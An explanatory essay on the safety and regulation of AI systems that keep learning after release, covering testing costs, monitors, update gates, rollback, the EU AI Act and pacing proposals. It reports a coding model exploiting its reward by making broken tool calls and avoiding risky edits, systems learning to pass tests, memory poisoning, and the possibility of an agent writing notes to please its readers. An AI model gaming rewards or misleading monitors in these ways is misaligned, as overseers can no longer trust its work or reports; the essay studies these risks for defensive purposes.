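Even without an attacker, copies that learn separately drift apart, so after a while no single test could describe them all. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) sorts continual learning into three levels, by whether a change lasts for one session, persists in stored notes or files, or alters the weights. At the second level, two offices' assistants may treat the same invoice differently even though they still have the same weights. At the third level their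 weights differ too, so the offices are no longer using the same model.

The Oxford analysis counts only changes to the weights as continual learning, because people can delete a harmful document but don't know how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a network. That justifies worrying more about weights, but not leaving notes out of the tests, since an agent's notes alone can make it less safe.

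In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a talk updated in February 2026, Chan says that today's release tests are too expensive to run continually. How serious this is depends on how many models there are, how often they update and how large the updates are. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model, updated every minute. In another, half of the world's adults have a personal assistant that keeps learning about their lives.

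### Three million trials a day

Suppose a developer wants to show that the office assistant pays a fraudulent invoice less than 0.1% of the time. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, that chance has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(0.999) ≈ 2,995

So the developer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,700. Both figures hold only if the trials resemble the invoices the assistant will really get, which is hard to arrange for fraudulent ones.

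A frozen model needs these trials only once, which takes a modest amount of computing time. If 1,000 offices have assistants that learn separately and the developer retests each one every day, checking for this single kind of failure takes 3 million trials a day. At a minute per trial, that is 50,000 hours of running time, about twice what the 1,000 assistants would use if they worked around the clock. For Chan's 500 companies with updates every minute, retesting after each one would take about 2.2 billion trials a day.

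The table shows some cheaper arrangements for the 1,000 assistants. The conclusions in the last column hold with about 95% confidence.

| Daily test | Trials | What it shows if nothing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Every copy in full | 3,000,000 | Any given copy fails less than 0.1% of the time |
| 30 random copies in full | 90,000 | No more than about a tenth of copies are worse than that |
| Three trials on every copy | 3,000 | The average across all copies is below 0.1% |
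| 20 trials on every copy, then full tests for the 2% that look unusual | 80,000 | The unusual copies are within the limit |
| One shared update, tested once | 3,000 | Every copy is within the limit, if all are identical |

An average across copies can hide a bad one. If one of 1,000 copies of an assistant paid 10% of fraudulent invoices, it would raise the average by only 0.01 percentage points, and testing that copy with three fraudulent invoices would have a 27% chance of catching the problem. Fully testing 30 copies could still leave up to 100 bad ones in use. Running full tests only when something looks unusual depends on how well the trigger detects bad copies.

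Sharing one update among all the copies saves the most by far, but it also spreads the same mistakes to every office and doesn't help with notes that differ between offices.

Chan suggests some lightweight checks that could serve as triggers. Probes, which read a model's internal activity, can detect harmful content about as well as a separate language model while using a fraction of the compute. Metamorphic tests check that behaviour stays the same when an irrelevant detail changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. An office assistant should treat an invoice the same way whichever font it arrives in, and testers can check this without knowing the right budget code. Chan notes that researchers hadn't yet applied these methods to continual learning, and doesn't expect the methods to be enough by themselves.

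Frequent testing can also make the tests less reliable. If the assistant learns from the test questions, or from feedback on its answers, it may learn to pass the test rather than to behave well. Testers can avoid this by switching learning off and testing a saved copy. Even then, a developer who keeps only the updates that pass a certain test will gradually select for systems that do well on it. New questions help, but someone has to keep writing them.

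### Testing how a system changes

Since nobody can test every version, Pacchiardi and colleagues propose studying how a system tends to change as it learns. Before release, testers would run many copies through long periods of simulated use, with inputs from the testers, simulated users and the system itself. At intervals, they would pause the learning and measure what each copy can do and tends to do. They would then use these measurements to train a monitor that predicts how a copy in real use is likely to change, ideally early enough for someone to step in.

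*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does part of this for agents with memory. It first tests an email assistant with memory on 1,867 messages from an Enron employee's mailbox. The assistant's violations increased over time, but so did those of an assistant without memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company approached collapse. Anyone who only counted incidents during use would therefore have attributed to memory an increase caused by the emails.

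To separate the two, they saved the assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and tested the assistant with each saved copy on the same 40 requests, without letting it store anything new. They counted a violation only if the assistant behaved safely without its memory and the unsafe content came from something it had stored. In simulated work for a medical practice and a university registrar, the violation rate rose to 30–50% for several memory designs that searched widely through old material. It mostly stayed at 10–20% for a design that favoured recent messages. These rates overstate the danger in ordinary use, because the researchers chose requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. Forty requests are enough to reveal a trend of this size, but 40 clean results would only show that the failure rate was below about 7%.

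One violation involved two emails, one promising £15,000 in severance pay and the other £25,000. The memory system summarised them as a range, and the assistant told a third employee to expect £20,000. Each email was accurate, so no check of the incoming messages would have found anything wrong.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues also built a monitor that checks what the assistant has retrieved before it answers. It caught 97% of violations in the medical tests and 98% in the registrar tests. But its overall scores imply that roughly half of its warnings in the medical tests and 60% in the registrar tests were false alarms. That is tolerable if a warning only makes the assistant answer without its memory, but burdensome if a person has to review each one.

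This monitor predicts the next answer. Predicting an agent's behaviour several months ahead is much harder, and Pacchiardi and colleagues describe two obstacles that could make it impossible for some systems. One is chaos, in which tiny differences grow exponentially. If two assistants' behaviour differs by 0.1% at first and the difference doubles every week, it exceeds 100% after ten weeks. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would extend a useful forecast by little more than three weeks.

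The other obstacle is that a system may settle into any of several stable patterns of behaviour, and the simulations may not reach all of them. Simulation can therefore reveal a bad pattern but can't prove that none exists, however many runs go well. For example, an assistant that has written a note calling a supplier dishonest might treat each of the supplier's later mistakes as further proof and write more notes saying so. If this happened in one office in 1,000, a test of 100 simulated offices would miss it about 90% of the time.

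Whether real systems behave like this is an open question. Pacchiardi and colleagues think developers could avoid the problem by choosing different learning methods, such as update rules that make slightly different copies more alike. Their proposal is mostly untested, but the experiments on memory show that testing can start now on the agents people already use.

### Dangerous knowledge that arrives later

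Some developers try to make a model safe by removing dangerous material from its pretraining data, so that it never learns, for example, how to make a biological weapon. This protection can hold up well against later tampering. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that models with 6.9 billion weights trained on filtered data withstood 10,000 further training steps on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

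In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made relearning harder still by training a model against the unwanted knowledge during pretraining, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with a billion weights trained this way needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one trained with filtering alone.

These methods give temporary protection, and how long it lasts depends on how fast the system learns. Suppose an assistant in a biology laboratory reads a million tokens a day, 1% of them on a subject that the developer filtered out. It would take about 82 years to read 300 million tokens on that subject. If 1,000 such assistants shared their updates, they would read that much together in 30 days. The filtered models were still resistant after 300 million tokens, but a system built to learn efficiently would probably need much less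 text than ordinary fine-tuning does.

A developer could also filter what the assistant learns after release. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* points out that this is harder than checking a customer's fine-tuning data, because a malicious user could supply the material one harmless-looking piece at a time. If the assistant stores its lessons as text, the filter can at least check that text. Even with a filter, the assistant can look up the missing knowledge online without learning it.

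*Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering didn't consistently protect models against later training towards toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. It suggests that filtering works better for precise scientific knowledge because that knowledge comes from a small number of documents, which a developer can remove. Continual learning therefore threatens filtering where it works best. Other oversight methods that assume a fixed system may weaken too.

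### Reading and limiting the changes

The simplest safeguard is to keep what the system learns in notes that people can read, and many products already do this. But people have to spend time reading the notes, and the system misses out on skills that notes can't teach. The safeguard can also fail when each note is harmless on its own, as in Zhao and colleagues' tests, or when a note's source is lost. If Hartley emails to say that its invoices don't need checking, the assistant might save "Hartley: no checks needed", which looks just like an instruction from the manager.

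*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes a promising fix for that problem. In one test across 350 pairs of cases, labelling each memory with what it was allowed to authorise cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to zero. The agents completed the same share of their authorised tasks with or without the labels, but that share was only about 40%.

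Developers can also limit how far a system may drift from the version that testers approved, and retest it automatically if it goes further. They then have to decide how to measure drift. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) suggests giving two versions the same requests and counting how often they choose a different type of response, such as answering, declining, asking a person or authorising an action. This takes little effort, but it misses changes within a type. If the old version authorised a payment to Hartley and the new one authorises a payment to a fraudster, the measured drift is zero.

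Comparing each version only with the one before it would also miss slow change. When Zhao and colleagues let an agent learn for more than 800 steps, its rate of unsafe behaviour rose from about 52% to over 55%, too gradually to show up from one step to the next. Testers should therefore compare each version with the released one. Even then, a limit on change that is tight enough to keep out harmful lessons will also block useful ones.

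The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also hopes developers will be able to monitor the mechanisms inside a model instead of its behaviour. If they knew, for example, that 50 particular features made the model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update. The check would be quick and might reveal damage before the behaviour changed. But it could mislead, as the refusal direction did in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's tests. As of January 2026, the initiative considered neither drift limits nor this kind of monitoring fully developed.

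### Approving updates before keeping them

A stricter approach keeps each update out of the working system until it passes a set of tests. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) adds that whatever proposes an update shouldn't also approve it. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to suggest new skills, but not to edit the security tests or extend its own permissions.

Cursor already uses a form of approval on a large scale. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer, based on users' reactions. In each round, Cursor gathers billions of tokens, adjusts all the weights and runs the new checkpoint through several sets of tests. It releases the checkpoint if it hasn't got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison between versions, this training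 raised the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied replies by 3.13%.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls when it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues noticed the rate of editing fall while monitoring the model, and changed the reward. Approval tests are therefore practical for a shared model, but the model also needs monitoring after release.

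Bad updates can also pass by luck. An update with a failure rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and if the system proposes 14 such updates, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will pass. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a gate that limits the total risk and gives each new update a smaller share of it. If the total is 5% and each update gets half of what is left, the tenth update needs about 9,900 trials without a failure instead of 3,000. This kind of gate may end up rejecting every update.

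The smaller a test is, the more its result depends on luck. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (2026) presents a working system in which an agent writes rules for itself, tests them by repeating at most five earlier sessions, and keeps only those that improve its results. Five sessions without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate was below about 45%.

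Caution also slows learning. In a simple simulated pushing task, Ma and Wu (2026) found that one cautious gate accepted no updates and another accepted 31.6%, according to *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026). In separate runs, a system that accepted every update learned better than one using either gate. A company under pressure to improve its product would notice the slower learning long before it noticed the benefit of caution.

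*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no automatic gate can accept every real improvement and reject every other update if it must handle any possible program and always reach a decision. The proof uses updates that refer to the gate itself, much like a program that works out what the gate will decide and then makes that decision wrong. The proof doesn't rule out safe gates, because in practice a developer can accept one that rejects some good updates. The paper also warns that the measured score can rise with every accepted update while the true quality falls.

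An approval test must also cover how an update combines with what the system already has. A skill for reading suppliers' emails and a skill for changing bank details might each be safe alone, but an assistant with both could redirect payments for anyone who emailed to ask. A test may also find no harm only because it didn't trigger the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark in which all 21 set-ups wrote unsafe skills, but only 15 still caused harm in a fresh session.

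### Undoing a bad update

Saved checkpoints let a developer go back to an earlier version. If 1,000 offices each have an adapter with a billion weights, saving all of them every night for a year takes about 730 terabytes. A large company can afford that much storage, and it could reduce the total by keeping fewer of the older copies.

Deciding how far back to go is harder. If a manager discovers in June that the assistant has been skipping a fraud check, someone has to find out when that began, because going back further than necessary throws away useful learning. The developer also has to restore the notes, tools and software that went with the old weights, because an old model may not work properly with newer ones.

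Deleting the source of a bad lesson often doesn't remove the lesson. Chen and colleagues report research on attacks in which an agent turns poisoned records into a skill. After the researchers deleted the records, 80% of the attacks still worked because the skill remained. To remove a lesson fully, a developer would need to track and delete everything that came from it, and Chen and colleagues found little research on whether such a clean-up works once the agent starts learning again. Rolling back the agent also can't recover money that has left the bank, so irreversible actions need separate limits.

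### Repeating safety training and releasing less often

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests that developers could give a learning system a little character training every day before returning it to use. Chan says that a full round of the reinforcement learning that shapes a model's behaviour is too expensive to repeat continually. A short refresher could be cheap. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, a method that included brief retraining slowed the loss of safety but didn't stop it. A refresher also covers only the situations the developer thinks to include, and too much of it could make the assistant refuse reasonable requests.

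Alternatively, a company could use the learning system only internally and release frozen snapshots as fast as it could test them. Developers already do something close to this, so it has been tried more than the other remedies. Its main drawback is delay. If testing takes a month, Monday's correction about Hartley reaches the office a month later, if it gets into the shared model at all. The least tested and perhaps most capable system would also be running inside the company, where a failure could do serious harm before outsiders knew about it.

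Abbas and colleagues propose a compromise that seems well suited to office work. New facts go into notes, which people can correct immediately. Only patterns that prove stable go into the weights, through less frequent, thoroughly tested updates. A better way of spotting duplicate invoices, for example, could wait for the next update. This doesn't remove the risks of notes, but it greatly reduces the number of changes that nobody can read.

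A developer could also match the safeguards to the possible harm. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends stricter release tests for agents with powerful tools than for assistants that can only read. It also recommends trying each update on a small share of real work first and rolling it back automatically if certain measures get worse.

### How continual learning could help oversight

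Learning after release could also make some faults easier to fix. When a frozen model misbehaves in a situation its developer didn't foresee, the quickest fix is usually to add a line to its instructions. A system that learns well could instead train on the correct behaviour within hours, and might apply the lesson to similar cases. Cursor's short cycle somewhat supports this, since real users complain about faults that a simulation would miss. But they are less likely to complain about a fault that suits them, such as an assistant that is too willing to break a rule. It's also uncertain whether a method that teaches skills well would correct values equally well.

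Monitors can already inspect an agent's actions and written reasoning. If the agent also stored its memories as readable notes, monitors could see what it had learned over several months. In a comment on *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, one reader suggested that what an agent chooses to remember might reveal its values better than its answers do, because that choice would be harder to fake. That may be true at first, but an agent that learned that people read its notes could start writing them for those people.

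Agents with detailed memories might also give better accounts of their own actions. Some developers train models to admit to misconduct, but the software has often removed the reasoning behind a model's actions from its context. With a detailed memory, the office assistant could explain in June why it paid Hartley early in March. The explanation would be useful only if the assistant was honest and its memory accurate, so the company would still need a separate record of the assistant's actions that the assistant couldn't edit.

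## Laws and company rules written for fixed models

Most rules for advanced AI apply at a particular moment, such as when a company finishes a large training run or releases a model. If the system then keeps learning, it can change a great deal without anyone having to test it again. The EU's AI Act covers systems that keep learning, but mainly in high-risk uses, and those duties don't start until December 2027. For general-purpose models, the developer often decides when a changed model counts as a new one.

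### Rules that assume a finished product

Legislators often use the computing power used to train a model as a rough measure of what it can do. The AI Act and California's SB 53 both place extra duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount. Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, points out that this measure becomes less reliable if models can gain abilities while in use. Audits done before release would go out of date for the same reason.

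Some experts would rather regulate a company's general practices than each of its models. Wilf-Townsend thinks continual learning could weaken this approach too, because important changes would happen after the model had left the company. AI companies understand the models best, but their customers would control much of what the models learned. Regulators might respond by requiring continuous monitoring, examining individual copies, or limiting how developers let models change. Monitoring every copy would raise privacy problems, since an AI assistant in an office, for example, would learn from the office's own files.

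*Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, groups continual learning with other improvements that don't come from the base model, such as better tools, more computing time per answer and access to restricted data. Developers can't anticipate all of these before release, so the paper suggests that they ask what a person with given resources could get the model to do in a given time, and that they keep testing after release. It also considers rules for the software built on models, the companies involved, what agents may do, and cloud providers.

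Goemans and colleagues accept that many of these alternatives may be hard to enforce. Another objection is that the base model still limits what any addition can achieve, so it remains the best thing to regulate. This objection is reasonable for tools but weaker for continual learning, because a system that updates its weights changes the base model itself.

### What the EU counts as a new system

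The AI Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Before selling one, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification".

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation research centre CERRE, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. The definition covers the whole system, so new weights, new tools and revised instructions can all count.

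The European Commission's *Recital 128* includes an exception for systems that keep learning. Changes to how they work aren't substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment.

Suppose the office assistant's developer sells a version that ranks job applicants and retrains it every week. The assessment might allow retraining on new applications of the same kind, as long as accuracy for men and women never differs by more than 2 percentage points. If the gap starts at 1 point and each update widens it by 0.3, the first three updates stay within the limit, but the fourth brings the gap to 2.2. The developer would then have to withdraw that update or get a new assessment. Adding a feature that judges applicants from videos would probably require a new assessment immediately.

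Providers can choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broader one allows more changes later but requires more testing at the start. Reassessment can take less work, because EU guidance on product rules doesn't require companies to repeat tests on aspects that a change hasn't affected. This works well for a machine with separate parts, but it's hard to know which aspects of a neural network a change has affected. Thede and colleagues found that training on legal material damaged a model's abilities in other languages, which few people would have thought to retest.

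The Act also deals with feedback loops. Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. If the ranking system favours graduates of one university, for example, the company will hire more of them, and the system may then learn from its own choices that these graduates are the ones who get hired.

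None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the technical standards for these duties are unfinished. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026).

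### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical AI in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

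This approach suits a device with one purpose and a clear measure of success. The manufacturer of software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, can test every update on scans with known answers and say in advance what error rate is acceptable. A general assistant has far too many uses to test them all, and its developer doesn't know what customers will teach it. General-purpose systems also usually lack an initial conformity assessment, as CERRE notes, so regulators have no approved version to compare a change with.

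Developers of general assistants could still borrow parts of the approach. They could name the kinds of data an update may use, set minimum scores on safety tests, and decide beforehand what result would make them restore an earlier version. Such a plan would cover known risks but not an ability nobody thought to test for.

Even in medicine, a change control plan for one product can miss how an update affects others. CERRE imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk and passes the score to two others, one that advises on anaesthetic doses and one that watches for problems after surgery. An update covered by the first system's plan improves its risk estimates for elderly patients. But the makers of the other two systems tested them with the old scores, so the alarms after surgery may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the system that raises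 them. Office assistants that pass work to each other could have the same problem.

### A threshold that small updates never reach

Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, a general-purpose model remains the same model whatever its original developer does to it after the main training run, even after release, so the developer's duties continue. A different company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power of the original training.

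Suppose a model with 100 billion weights took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, which puts the threshold at 10²⁵. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. If another company fine-tunes the model every week on 10 million tokens of customers' work, each update uses

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations

Even if all its updates counted together, the company would take about 1.7 million weeks, or 32,000 years, to reach the threshold.

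The threshold sensibly spares small businesses from duties meant for large AI developers, but it is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o give malicious answers on many subjects by training it on only 6,000 examples.

The rules are stricter for developers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, and the EU's code of practice for them includes monitoring after release. This is probably the part of EU law that best fits a general-purpose model that keeps learning, but it depends heavily on how well developers monitor their own models.

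The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that kept its learning system in-house and released only frozen snapshots might therefore avoid some duties, although putting a system into service for the company's own use can fall outside the exemption.

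### Who decides that a model has changed enough

In May 2026, after companies objected, the White House dropped a planned order for the government to test each advanced model for 90 days, according to *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026). The government's later framework for access to models before release is voluntary. So is a safety pact that six rival companies signed at the White House in September, which doesn't require outside audits.

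A rule that requires testing before release depends on what counts as a release. If only the first version counts, a developer could test a model once and then update it every week for years without testing it again. If every update counts, a 90-day test would delay each weekly improvement by three months, and about a dozen versions would be in testing at any time.

Under SB 53, large developers have to publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The law leaves much of the decision about which modifications are substantial to the developer, whose safety framework has to explain how it decides.

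Some companies have set numerical triggers for testing their models. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training that also accounts for better methods) or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. In its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these policies.

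For a system that learns from its users, the time limits are much more useful than the compute limits, which small updates would rarely reach. A six-month limit still allows 26 weekly updates between full assessments. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, three rounds of harmless training raised the share of harmful requests that one model carried out from 6% to a third. Weekly updates would usually be smaller than those rounds, and a developer could test for refusals far more often than it runs a full assessment.

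In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) calls for stronger laws covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of development generally. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. This would cover systems that a company never releases, but a developer could still argue that this week's version isn't a new model. The outside evaluators would help here because they would have roughly the same access as employees and could see what had changed.

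### A wait before a model helps build its successor

Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period before a company can use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could extend it. In a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), Amodei explains that AI can't yet build its own successor without human involvement but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to let it do so.

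Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which is much shorter than the one its CEO, Dario Amodei, recommends for the whole industry, and the company can change it at any time. Anthropic also moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January to improve its safeguards, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting period would probably slow AI progress only modestly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is small because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly behind. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months,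 and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from versions of the same forecasting model, so their rough agreement is only weak evidence that they are right. Lifland assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement.

That assumption matters a great deal for continual learning. Suppose a rule requires a wait only for models that are at least 10% more capable than the previous version, on some agreed measure. A system updated weekly, with each version 1% more capable than the last, would never trigger the wait, although after ten weeks it would be 10.5% more capable than at the start.

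*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a forum post by annawang (2026), suggests a way round this. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, for each checkpoint it wanted to use. For a fixed number of days after that, it could use the checkpoint only for safety testing. The rule would apply to a family of models as soon as any checkpoint was substantially more capable than the last model to finish its waiting period, so the tenth weekly update in the example would trigger it.

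Training could continue during the wait, so a company with weekly updates and a 14-day wait would use versions about two weeks old. A rule that restarted the whole system's wait whenever its weights changed would permanently keep a system that learns weekly out of AI research. Either rule could miss changes outside the weights, because an agent that wrote itself better notes and tools would still have the same hash.

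### Copying by distillation

Rules based on computing power can also miss models taught by other models. A student model can acquire much of its teacher's ability with a small fraction of the computing power, so it may fall below a threshold that covered the teacher. Tests of the teacher also don't show that the student is safe.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, distinguishes authorised from adversarial distillation in its *Issue Brief* (2026). Authorised distillation happens within one company or under a permissive licence. In adversarial distillation, malicious actors collect a model's outputs, often covertly and against the developer's terms, to train a copy. The forum's main safety concern is that the copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards.

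Someone copying a model might ask it to write out its reasoning on hard scientific problems, improve a draft chain of reasoning, or explain in detail how it grades answers. The forum acknowledges that people also make these requests for ordinary reasons, which makes copying hard to detect. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude to copy it. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a company would have to look for patterns across many accounts.

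Restrictions make most sense where a copy would have dangerous abilities and no safeguards. But the forum's members also have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. Authorisation is also a poor guide to whether distillation is safe, because a company can distil its own model carelessly and a university that breaks a model's terms of use might test its student model thoroughly. Blocking requests for reasoning or grading would also hinder outside researchers who study how models behave. Requiring tests of any sufficiently capable student model, whoever trained it, would address the safety problem more directly, though it wouldn't stop a developer willing to break the law.

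A system that learns from its customers could also copy another model by accident. If staff draft letters with a rival developer's chatbot, the office assistant's next update will train on that chatbot's outputs, possibly against the rival's terms. The assistant's developer may have no practical way to tell which letters the chatbot helped draft.

### An office assistant with weekly updates

Suppose a software company builds the office assistant on another developer's model and updates it every week using customers' work. Filing invoices isn't a high-risk use, so the EU's rules on substantial modification don't apply. The updates are also far too small to make the company a provider of a general-purpose model. After a year of updates, the assistant could behave very differently from the version that customers bought, and the AI Act might not have required the company to repeat any tests.

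This could change if customers began using the assistant to hire people. A customer that deliberately turned it into a recruitment tool would become the provider of a high-risk system and, from December 2027, would need a conformity assessment. CERRE considers the position unclear if staff merely ask it to summarise CVs. The hardest case is one in which the assistant gradually learns to rank applicants from staff corrections, without anyone deciding that it should. CERRE says the Act's rule on changes of purpose is "not well-suited" to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

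Someone may still be liable if the assistant causes harm. Wilf-Townsend gives the example of an insurance agent who unintentionally teaches a specialised tool to discriminate illegally by using it. The agent caused the change but may not have understood the risk. The tool's maker adapted it for insurance, and the original developer had taken effective precautions against discrimination. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that liability should depend on fault and that obeying AI regulations shouldn't protect a company from it.

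Responsibility for a bad update to the office assistant should depend largely on who controls the learning. If it happens on the software company's servers, the company chooses what the assistant is rewarded for and can test or stop each update, so it should bear most of the responsibility. If each customer trains a copy on its own computers, the company can do much less, and the customer probably can't tell a good update from a bad one. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider a product's ability to keep learning when deciding whether it was defective. A software company facing a claim that its assistant was defective would want a record of what the assistant learned each week and from whom.
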